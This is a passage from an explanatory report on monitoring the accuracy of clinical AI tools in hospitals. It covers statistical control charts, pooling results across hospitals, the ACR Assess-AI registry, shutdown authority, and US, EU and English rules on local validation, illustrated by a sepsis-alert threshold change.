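With 20 cases a month, the standard error is 8.9 percentage points, so a 15-point drop is 1.7 standard errors. Chance alone often produces a month nearly that bad. With 200 cases, the standard error is 2.8 points and the same drop is 5.3 standard errors, which chance would almost never produce.

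A hospital can do this routinely with a *control chart*. The hospital plots its result each month against the expected value and investigates any result beyond a set limit, usually three standard errors from the expected value.

| | 20 cases a month | 200 cases a month |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the system should detect | 16 | 160 |
| The hospital investigates if it detects | 10 or fewer | 143 or fewer |
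| Chance of an alarm each month if sensitivity has fallen to 65% | 12% | 98% |
| Chance of a false alarm each month | Under 0.3% | Under 0.3% |

The large hospital will almost certainly notice in the first month. The small one will take about eight months on average, and in that time the system will miss about 25 more patients than it should.

Limits of two standard errors would raise the small hospital's chance of noticing to 40% a month, but would give it a false alarm in about 3% of normal months. A single hospital might accept that, but a central office watching 100 such hospitals would have to investigate about three false alarms every month.

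The small hospital can do better by adding up its results over time. At 80% sensitivity it should miss four of its 20 cases each month, and at 65% it should miss seven. It therefore keeps a running total:

new total = old total + cases missed this month − 5.5,

and resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative. The 5.5 is halfway between four and seven, so the total stays near zero while the system works normally and tends to rise after the drop. Suppose the hospital investigates when the total passes 5.5. If the system misses 7, 6, 8 and 7 cases in four successive months, the total goes from 1.5 to 2, 4.5 and 6, and the hospital investigates in the fourth month. The ordinary chart would still show nothing, because it requires ten missed cases in one month. On average, the running total reveals the drop in a little under five months instead of eight, with no more false alarms.

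Statisticians call this a cumulative sum chart. Wright and colleagues recommended that hospitals try such methods on their alert counts, but there is little evidence about which method works best for clinical AI. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) describes the research as sparse and too varied to compare easily.

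Every version of the chart also assumes that the hospital knows how many cases it had. If staff find only the cases that the system flags, its sensitivity will look perfect.

### Combining results from several hospitals

A small hospital can also learn from others that use the same system. *Partial pooling* moves each hospital's result towards the average across hospitals, and moves it further when the hospital has fewer cases. The formula that combined local and national resistance rates works here, with the hospitals' average sensitivity in place of the national rate. If their true sensitivities average 80% and typically differ from that by about five percentage points, the average should count as about 63 cases. A hospital that detects 13 of 20 cases then gets an estimate of (13 + 63 × 0.8) / (20 + 63), or 76%.

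| Hospital's own results | Own sensitivity | Pooled estimate | Chance that the true figure is below 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 of 20 cases | 65% | 76% | About 10% |
| 130 of 200 cases | 65% | 69% | About 70% |
| 156 of 240 cases | 65% | 68% | About 75% |

The first and last rows could be the same small hospital after one month and after one year. With the pooled estimate, one bad month doesn't trigger an alarm, but a problem still shows up if the bad results continue. The Kenyan trial of AI Consult used partial pooling to estimate the tool's effect at each of its 16 clinics, but only once, at the end of the trial, and not as a routine check.

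Pooling can also hide a failure at one hospital. The formula assumes that the small hospital probably resembles the others, and a hospital with a broken data connection does not. If the alert there has missed all of the last 20 cases, the pooled estimate is still 61%. The central office should therefore check each hospital's own chart alongside the pooled figure, and telephone the hospital about a result that extreme, whatever the pooled estimate.

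Some faults affect every hospital at once, and for these, adding the hospitals' cases together works better. If a new software version lowers sensitivity to 65% at ten small hospitals, the drop is 1.7 standard errors at each hospital but 5.3 across their 200 combined cases. A fault at only one of the ten, such as a changed drug code, would barely move the combined figure.

### Sharing counts instead of patient records

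Hospitals can make these comparisons without exchanging patient records. Each month, a hospital could divide its patients into ten bands by risk score and report how many were in each band and how many of those had the condition. From these 20 numbers, a central office can check calibration, calculate sensitivity and positive predictive value at any threshold between two bands, and estimate the AUROC. Patel and colleagues did something similar once for the Epic sepsis model, combining the separate AUROCs from nine hospitals without needing the patients' records.

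The counts are comparable only if hospitals define a case the same way. Hospitals that have retrained a model should compare sensitivities rather than scores. Even counts can reveal something about a patient if a small hospital reports a single case in a band, so the hospital may have to combine several months of counts before sending them.

The central office can tell from summaries that a hospital's results are poor, but only someone at the hospital can look at individual patients to find out why.

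### Central or local monitoring

The software's vendor can often detect a shared fault first, because it has data from many customers and knows when it released each version. Lunit, for example, makes software that helps radiologists read mammograms. In November 2026 it introduced a tool that tracks how its products perform at each customer's site and how the site's screening results change (Imaging Technology News, *Lunit Introduces AI Monitoring to Aid Breast Imaging Programs*, 2026). A small clinic may have no other practical way to get such figures. But a vendor has a commercial interest in good results, and its choice of measure affects those results, as Epic's definition of sepsis did.

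A health system's central office doesn't sell the product and can employ analysts that a small hospital couldn't afford. But it may not hear that one laboratory has bought a new analyser or that one ward has changed how it records blood pressure. Local staff know about these changes and can open a patient's record to see what went wrong. But without figures from other hospitals, they can't easily tell whether a sensitivity of 70% is normal for the product or a sign of a fault at their hospital.

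Central monitoring is better at catching shared faults and slow declines, while local monitoring is better at catching broken connections and individual errors. Using both costs more than using either alone, but it covers all of these problems, provided that each side knows what the other expects it to watch.

### The Assess-AI registry

The American College of Radiology, the professional body for American radiologists, runs a combined monitoring arrangement for software that reads medical images. It introduced the Assess-AI registry in late 2024, and by 2026 the registry covered 12 tasks, including finding bleeding in the brain, blood clots in the lungs and broken bones in the neck.

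According to the American College of Radiology (ACR), software at each hospital in the registry removes details that identify patients and sends the ACR the AI system's result, information about the scan and the text of the radiologist's report. A language model extracts the radiologist's finding from the report, and the registry compares it with the AI system's result. The hospital can then see how often the two agree over time and how its figures compare with national ones. When the AI system and the radiologist disagree, staff can look up the original scan with a separate tool at the hospital.

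According to the American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI*, a hospital can compare itself with hospitals nationwide or only with those in its region, of its type or in a similar setting, urban or rural. The registry also tracks scanners, imaging protocols and software versions, so a hospital whose agreement rate falls can check whether it installed a new scanner that month.

The registry can check every scan by treating the radiologist's report as the correct answer, but the report can be wrong. Suppose 40 of 1,000 head scans show bleeding. Radiologists report 38 of these, and the AI system flags 34 of the 38. The registry calculates a sensitivity of 34/38, or 89%. If the system also missed the two cases that the radiologists missed, its true sensitivity is 34/40, or 85%, and the registry counts both mistakes as agreement. If the system correctly flagged those two cases, the registry counts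 them as false alarms.

Radiologists may also see the AI system's result before they write the report. If they accept a wrong result, agreement between the report and the AI system rises. A hospital where radiologists follow the AI system too readily could therefore look better than one where they correct it. The language model can also misread a report, and Awais and Rehman warn against treating such models as an infallible standard. To find errors that the radiologist and the AI system share, a hospital still needs a sample of scans that a second radiologist reads without seeing either result, or for which later tests settle the diagnosis.

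Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reported that only four health systems were fully connected to the registry, with dozens more preparing to join. By then, 22 health systems with 965 facilities had joined ARCH-AI, the ACR's recognition scheme. According to AHRA, an association of imaging managers, ARCH-AI asks organisations to attest that they follow good practice. That presumably takes less work than connecting a hospital's data to the registry.

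Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026) reports that the ACR will begin accrediting imaging facilities that use AI, starting with ten pilot sites in early 2027. Independent assessors will examine how each site tests a system before use and monitors it afterwards.

Other kinds of decision support would be harder to monitor this way. A radiologist writes a report on nearly every scan, so the registry can compare the AI system's findings with the radiologist's, but nobody writes a similar report on whether each antibiotic was the best choice.

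### Should every hospital keep testing?

In 2023 Youssef and colleagues argued in *Nature Medicine* that recurring local validation should replace the usual practice of testing a model at a few outside hospitals and treating the result as proof that it will work elsewhere. Good performance at one hospital is weak evidence of how a model will perform at another, and even a local result from last year may no longer hold. Awais and Rehman make the same case by comparison with antibiograms, the tables hospitals use to track antibiotic resistance. A hospital wouldn't choose antibiotics using another hospital's table or its own from ten years ago, so it should keep an equally local and current record of how each AI system performs.

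There is some evidence that performance changes over time. Bielick and colleagues cite a study of 1.83 million records over two and a half years, in which four of the best models gradually became less accurate, most noticeably after one year. The Duke sepsis model, however, still did well on patients from later years and another state, so not every model necessarily needs a new test each year. But a hospital can't know in advance whether the model it has bought will become less accurate.

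The main objection to this monitoring is that small hospitals cannot afford staff to extract the data, clinicians to review records and somebody to analyse the results. Even with the money, they may have too few cases. A hospital needs about 246 cases to estimate a sensitivity of 80% to within five percentage points. Collecting them would take about a year at a hospital with 20 cases a month, but about ten years at one with two.

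Bielick and colleagues accept that the cost is real, but they ask whether hospitals that cannot test a system safely should use it at all. They also want vendors to supply ready-made testing tools, governments to pay for shared ones, and similar hospitals to pool their data when each has too few cases.

The suggestion that some hospitals should do without AI also has a drawback. Small hospitals often lack specialists, and inexperienced doctors can benefit even from an imperfect system, as they did with the Leeds program. The decision should therefore depend partly on how much harm a mistake could do. After a few basic checks, a hospital could reasonably use a system that reminds doctors to order a harmless blood test, but it should want much better evidence before following one that advises against intensive care.

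Some monitoring also takes few resources. Awais and Rehman propose a minimum for departments without data scientists. Before launch, staff compare the system with radiologists or another accepted standard on a representative set of local scans, including scans from each main type of scanner. After launch, they count alerts, overrides and disagreements, and note any change in equipment or protocol. Staff could then notice that an alert had stopped, but they couldn't measure a small loss of accuracy.

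### What American hospitals do now

Bielick and colleagues cite 2023 survey data from 2,425 American hospitals. Among hospitals with predictive models, 61% tested the models' accuracy on their own patients and 44% tested for bias, meaning worse results for some groups of patients. Rural hospitals, small remote ones and those in deprived areas ran these tests less often than hospitals with more resources. A hospital that tested its model only once would presumably count among the 61%, so the share that monitored continuously may have been lower.

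Clinicians may have little part in the monitoring that does take place. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI systems. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to oversee the system after launch. Yesil's conclusion that oversight vanishes once a system goes live is too strong, because researchers often finish a study soon after launch, and a hospital may have a committee that they had no reason to mention. Still, the clinicians who use a system are usually the first to see its mistakes, and at Brigham and Women's they often knew about faults that the system's developers and safety leaders had not heard of.

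A national effort in the United States is at an early stage. On 18 November 2026, Marcus Schabacker announced a contract between the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and ECRI, the non-profit he heads, which studies the safety of medical products. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), ECRI will help develop a way to measure how AI devices perform over time in the hospitals that use them, and it is looking for hospitals to take part. Schabacker gave no timetable or budget.

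ECRI has also opened its reporting network for faulty medical devices to problems with AI, and has received the first reports. If several hospitals report the same fault, ECRI could warn others before they notice it. But hospitals can only report faults that somebody has noticed. The network could have helped with the mammogram advice for a baby boy, but not with the missing thyroid reminders, so the planned measurements matter more for faults that nobody notices.

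### Who watches what, and who can switch it off

*Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, found little mature evidence from systems in routine care on how to organise monitoring. The arrangement below is therefore a proposal based on the failures and calculations above. It assumes a sepsis alert that one health system uses at several hospitals.

| Who | What they watch | How often |
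|---|---|---|
| Each hospital's IT staff | Test patients, inputs and number of alerts | Automatically every day, and after every change to codes or software |
| A named senior clinician at each hospital | Override reasons, complaints and a sample of missed cases | Every month |
| The health system's central office | Each hospital's running total, pooled estimates and calibration | Every month |
| The vendor | Faults that several customers share | Continuously, with a warning to every customer |
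| The hospital and the central office together | Full local validation | Every year, and after a major change in the software, patients or equipment |

A small independent hospital has no central office. It could ask a larger hospital nearby, a regional network or a registry to do the central office's part of the work, and it could send them monthly counts instead of patient records.

Before anything goes wrong, the hospital must also decide who can stop the system. Schabacker urged hospitals to do this, and *Health Data Management* separates three decisions: overriding the system for one patient, suspending it across a unit, and bringing it back into use. Any clinician treating a patient should be able to override the system for that patient. The named senior clinician, or a deputy on duty at night, should be able to switch it off for the whole hospital without asking the vendor or the central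 office. The central office should be able to switch it off everywhere if a fault could affect every hospital.

A monitoring alarm doesn't always justify switching a system off. If the sepsis alert's sensitivity falls from 80% to 65%, it still detects 13 of 20 cases, and switching it off could leave staff to find all 20 unaided. The hospital should warn staff, look for the cause and keep the alert on unless its false alarms are doing more harm than the alert prevents. But if a system recommends a drug to a patient with a recorded allergy to it, staff should switch off its drug recommendations at once, because it has broken a hard constraint and may do so again with the next patient.

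Where possible, the system should keep running silently after a shutdown so the hospital can see whether a repair has worked. Staff also need a written routine for working without it, such as checking every patient's vital signs against a short list at each change of shift. Before the system returns, someone other than the person who repaired it should rerun the test patients, including those for alerts that seemed unaffected. The senior clinician and the central office should then both agree to the restart.

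## Who must check that a system works locally

Hospitals that monitor their systems this way mostly do so by choice. As of December 2026, no general rule in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom requires a hospital to measure a purchased system's accuracy on its own patients before using it. All three place other duties on developers and hospitals, some of which are about to change.

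| | What the developer must show | What the hospital must do | Is a test on local patients compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, software that counts as a medical device | That it is safe and effective for its intended use, often by comparison with an earlier device | Report deaths and serious injuries it may have caused | No |
| United States, exempt software | Nothing to the FDA | Nothing for the FDA | No |
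| European Union | That it meets device law and, from August 2028, the AI Act | From August 2028, follow the instructions, monitor the system and report risks | No, but the developer's data must suit the intended setting |
| England | That it meets device law, if it is a device, and has a safety case | Keep its own hazard log and safety case | It must assess the risks locally, but no fixed accuracy test applies |

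### Which software the FDA regulates

In 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software from the rules on medical devices. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency revised in January, explains which software qualifies. It must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from a laboratory test or a monitor.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
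3. It makes recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, and so does not have to rely primarily on the software.

Software that reads scans therefore remains a device, as the law firm Cooley points out in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). An antibiotic prompt that shows the doctor a patient's earlier cultures and the local guide could be exempt. A sepsis alert is a harder case because it may combine hundreds of small decision trees, which a doctor with a very ill patient has little time to examine. The FDA's 2022 guidance counted sepsis alerts as devices. The 2026 version replaced it, but the fourth condition is part of the law and still applies.

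This condition matters because exempt software avoids the FDA's requirements before and after it goes on sale, according to Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The clinician is then the main safeguard. Faegre Drinker's *Key Updates in FDA’s 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) adds that the FDA expects developers of exempt software to supply clear documentation for clinicians to review.

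A clinician cannot discover most local failures by reviewing the basis of one recommendation. A doctor may see that an alert came from a fast pulse and a high white cell count, and agree that both are worrying. But the doctor cannot tell from that explanation that the hospital's threshold misses 40% of sepsis cases. In those cases no alert appears, so the doctor has no explanation to review.

Developers of device software have to give the FDA evidence that it works for its intended use, but they don't have to test it again at each hospital that buys it. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) reports that on 7 January 2026 the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of software devices, which reduced its advice on what that evidence should contain.

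### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

A developer that improves a device normally needs new permission from the FDA for each important change. To avoid this, it can submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. The plan lists the intended changes, the tests each must pass and the risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application.

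These plans can allow site-specific versions. The FDA's guidance on them distinguishes changes made to every copy of a device from changes that differ between hospitals. A sepsis vendor could, for example, propose to recalibrate its model at each hospital and use the new version only if it catches at least 60% of cases in a test on that hospital's patients. By approving such a plan, the FDA would be approving a form of local validation, but only for vendors that asked for it.

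The plan covers only the developer's changes, not what a hospital decides to do. Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, describe such plans as a move towards continuous assessment. But their review of 22 studies found that American hospitals and regulators monitor AI systems too little after the systems go live, and that responsibility for this monitoring is unclear.

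### Disclosure rules that are about to end

A separate American agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), certifies electronic record software. Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool has had to give users 31 facts about that tool. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists some of them: who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, the data it learned from, how well it performs and how the developer will maintain it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) also lists unsuitable uses. One of the 31 was how valid the tool is in local data, but a developer could state that it had no such information.

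A label of this kind can help a hospital decide what to test, although it cannot show how a model will perform there. For instance, a hospital that learned that a sepsis model had been trained on billing codes would have reason to test it against another definition of sepsis.

In October 2026 ONC cancelled the requirement. It had proposed removing 34 of the 60 certification criteria, and although the final rule removes only 14, it still ends these "model cards", according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. The rule also ends the requirement for developers to carry out the risk management that came with them. According to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the rule takes effect on 27 December, 60 days after its publication on 28 October, with some parts following on 1 January, so the old duty still formally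 applies in early December. Hospitals can continue to ask for the same facts in their contracts, though a small hospital has less power to insist.

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, a private body that accredits most American hospitals, published guidance with the Coalition for Health AI, a non-profit whose members include health systems and technology companies. The guidance advises hospitals to ask whether a vendor tested its system on patients like theirs, and to keep monitoring it after launch, most closely where it influences treatment. The guidance was voluntary when published and was not a condition of accreditation.

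### The European Union: the intended setting

The EU treats most software that informs diagnosis or treatment as a medical device, and an independent body usually has to check the manufacturer's evidence. The AI Act classes such software as high-risk and adds duties for its developers ("providers") and the organisations that use it ("deployers").

Article 10 comes closest to addressing local accuracy. The developer's data must take account of the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which people will use the system, but only as far as the intended purpose requires (text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). A developer that sells a sepsis model for European emergency departments would find it hard to justify using only data from American intensive care, but it would not need data from every emergency department that buys the model.

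The European Commission's *Article 26* requires hospitals to follow the system's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months and report risks. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*, a hospital that controls the input data must also make sure they are relevant and representative. This duty would presumably cover a drug code that the hospital changed without updating its alerts.

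The duty to monitor has a weakness, because the developer largely decides how closely hospitals watch its own product. Article 26 requires hospitals to monitor a system "on the basis of the instructions for use", which the developer writes. If the instructions call for a monthly check of missed cases, the hospital has to carry one out. If they call only for reporting obvious faults, the hospital has to do little more under Article 26.

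The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 and 2027, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 August 2028 for medical devices and to 2 December 2027 for a separate list of uses that includes the triage of emergency patients. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. Only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date.

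Many systems will also be exempt for longer. A developer that has sold at least one copy of a model before the rules start can keep selling that model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. For systems intended for public authorities, which may include many public hospitals, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

### Will medical devices stay in the AI Act?

For now, both device law and the AI Act apply to medical software, and one joint assessment covers both. The 2026 regulation requires the European Commission to specify by August 2027 where device law already gives equal protection, so that developers do not have to meet the same duty twice.

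The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would move medical devices to a part of the AI Act where most of the Act's duties do not apply directly. Later changes to device law would have to replace those duties. The European Parliament was due to vote on the revision of device law in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

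Such a move could remove the hospital's duties. The 2026 regulation has already transferred machinery in the same way, and it lists the articles that the Commission must carry over into machinery law. The list includes the developer's duties on data, risk management, records and monitoring, but omits Article 26, which contains the hospital's duties. If lawmakers used the same list for medical devices, developers would keep most of their obligations, but hospitals would lose the explicit duty to monitor that they were due to acquire.

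### England: a safety case on both sides

In Great Britain, software with a medical purpose must meet device regulations from 2002, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency enforces. Much of this software falls into the lowest risk class, in which manufacturers declare their own compliance.

The English health service adds a second layer of requirements for any health software that could affect patients' safety, whether or not it is a medical device. According to NHS England's guide to decision support, the standard DCB0129 binds the manufacturer and DCB0160 binds the organisation that uses the product. Each must log the possible hazards, reduce them and argue in a safety case that the system is safe enough. A clinical safety officer signs the safety case.

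One hazard with a sepsis alert is that a broken laboratory connection could stop it from appearing. The hospital might record a nightly check with a test patient as the safeguard. The manufacturer cannot do this alone because it doesn't know how each hospital's laboratory sends its results.

NHS England also advises hospitals to validate each use of decision support in its own context, and to review thresholds against performance data and local guidelines. This is the most direct official advice on local fit in any of the three systems. But the standards require a risk assessment without specifying a statistical test, so a hospital could complete its hazard log without measuring how many cases are missed at its threshold.

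### A hospital changes the threshold

When a hospital changes a model's alert threshold, someone must be responsible for testing the change. Suppose a hospital with 200 sepsis cases a year buys a model that alerts at a score of 20 and catches 70% of those cases. After nurses complain about false alarms, the hospital raises the threshold to 30 without testing the change. The model now catches 55% of cases, or 110 a year instead of 140. One of the 30 additional patients it misses each year has a score that peaks at 26, which would have triggered an alert under the old threshold. She gets antibiotics six hours late and permanently loses most of her kidney function.

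In England, the hospital had to check that the system worked locally. DCB0160 applies to changes in a system already in use as well as to its first installation. Staff should have added the risk of missed cases to the hazard log, and the clinical safety officer should have approved the new threshold. It is unclear how much evidence would have been enough. A careful officer would have wanted the number of cases between the two thresholds, but the hospital might argue that a discussion among senior clinicians was adequate.

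In the EU, who must check that a system works locally depends on the manufacturer's instructions. If the instructions let hospitals choose any threshold from 15 to 40, the manufacturer needed evidence that the model was safe across that range. If the instructions fixed the threshold at 20 and the hospital changed it, the hospital may have taken over the manufacturer's legal duties, because device law transfers them to anyone who modifies a device in a way that could affect its compliance.

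From August 2028 the AI Act will add a similar rule. A hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system will take on the developer's obligations (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). The original developer will then have to give the hospital technical documents, a list of known failures and access for testing. A modification is substantial if the developer did not foresee it in the original assessment and it affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. It is unsettled whether ten points on a sepsis score would qualify, and the Commission has not yet issued the guidelines meant to explain these duties.

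In the United States, possibly nobody had to check that the new threshold worked at this hospital. If the alert is exempt from regulation as a medical device, no FDA rule required the vendor or the hospital to test the threshold. If the alert is a device and the vendor's authorised instructions allow a threshold of 30, the vendor should have tested that setting, but did not have to test it on this hospital's patients. If the instructions do not allow it, the vendor's change plan does not cover it, and it is unclear whether the FDA would treat the hospital as a manufacturer.

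The patient could still sue for negligence under state law. A court would ask what a reasonably careful hospital would have done, and her lawyers could point to the Joint Commission's guidance even though it was voluntary. The hospital might reply that most nearby hospitals don't test their thresholds either.

She would also have to show that the change caused her injury. In England and many American states, that usually means showing that an alert would more likely than not have prevented the injury. Suppose staff respond in time to only 40% of correct alerts, and that a timely response would always prevent the injury. The new threshold then harms about 12 of the 30 extra patients it misses each year. But each of the 30 has only a 40% chance of having been harmed by the change. Because all of them could therefore lose in court, lawsuits are a poor substitute for a duty to test before the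 change.

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt new product liability rules that treat software as a product. Under these rules, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can be liable as its manufacturer. This may help some patients, but it again depends on what counts as substantial.

### Lighter or stricter duties

ONC argued for ending the disclosures mainly because nobody had shown them to be clinically useful, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. It also wanted to reduce developers' costs. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reports projected savings of $1.5 billion, but that figure covers the whole rule, not just the disclosures. The lack of proven benefit is weak evidence against the disclosures, since they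 had applied for less than a year when ONC proposed to remove them. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared them to a nutrition label, and few people would judge food labels by whether they had improved health within a year.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU's AI Act is too demanding of high-risk systems and that postponing its requirements only delayed the problem. Heavy requirements also favour large hospitals, which can afford lawyers and analysts. A small hospital that can't may decide to do without a useful system.

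Strict rules can discourage hospitals from adapting a system to local conditions. If a hospital becomes legally responsible as a manufacturer when it changes a threshold, the legally safest choice is to keep the vendor's setting. That could be bad for patients, because the sepsis studies found that hospitals need very different thresholds.

The German testing association TÜV-Verband warns in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) against taking medical devices out of the AI Act. It has an interest in the outcome because its members earn money from testing products. CPME (2026), which represents European doctors and has no testing business, also wants to keep the present framework. Experience with voluntary testing supports their position, since American hospitals with fewer resources test their predictive models less often. A vendor's original data are also least likely to represent these hospitals.

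Cost is a strong argument against a full local validation at every hospital every year, but a much weaker one against checking a changed threshold. The hospital in the example already had a year of stored scores, so an analyst only had to count the patients with sepsis whose highest score before onset was between 20 and 29. The analyst would have found about 30 patients. That count might be slightly low, because some earlier alerts may have prevented sepsis, but it would have shown the hospital what it was giving up for fewer false alarms.

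Even a small hospital could do this. With two cases a month it has 24 in a year, far too few to measure sensitivity well. But if 15% of cases fall between the two thresholds, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.85²⁴ = 0.98, or 98%.

Before a user changes the alert threshold, a vendor's settings page could show how many of last year's patients would have gone without an alert at the new threshold. Lawmakers could require this feature without treating every hospital as a manufacturer.
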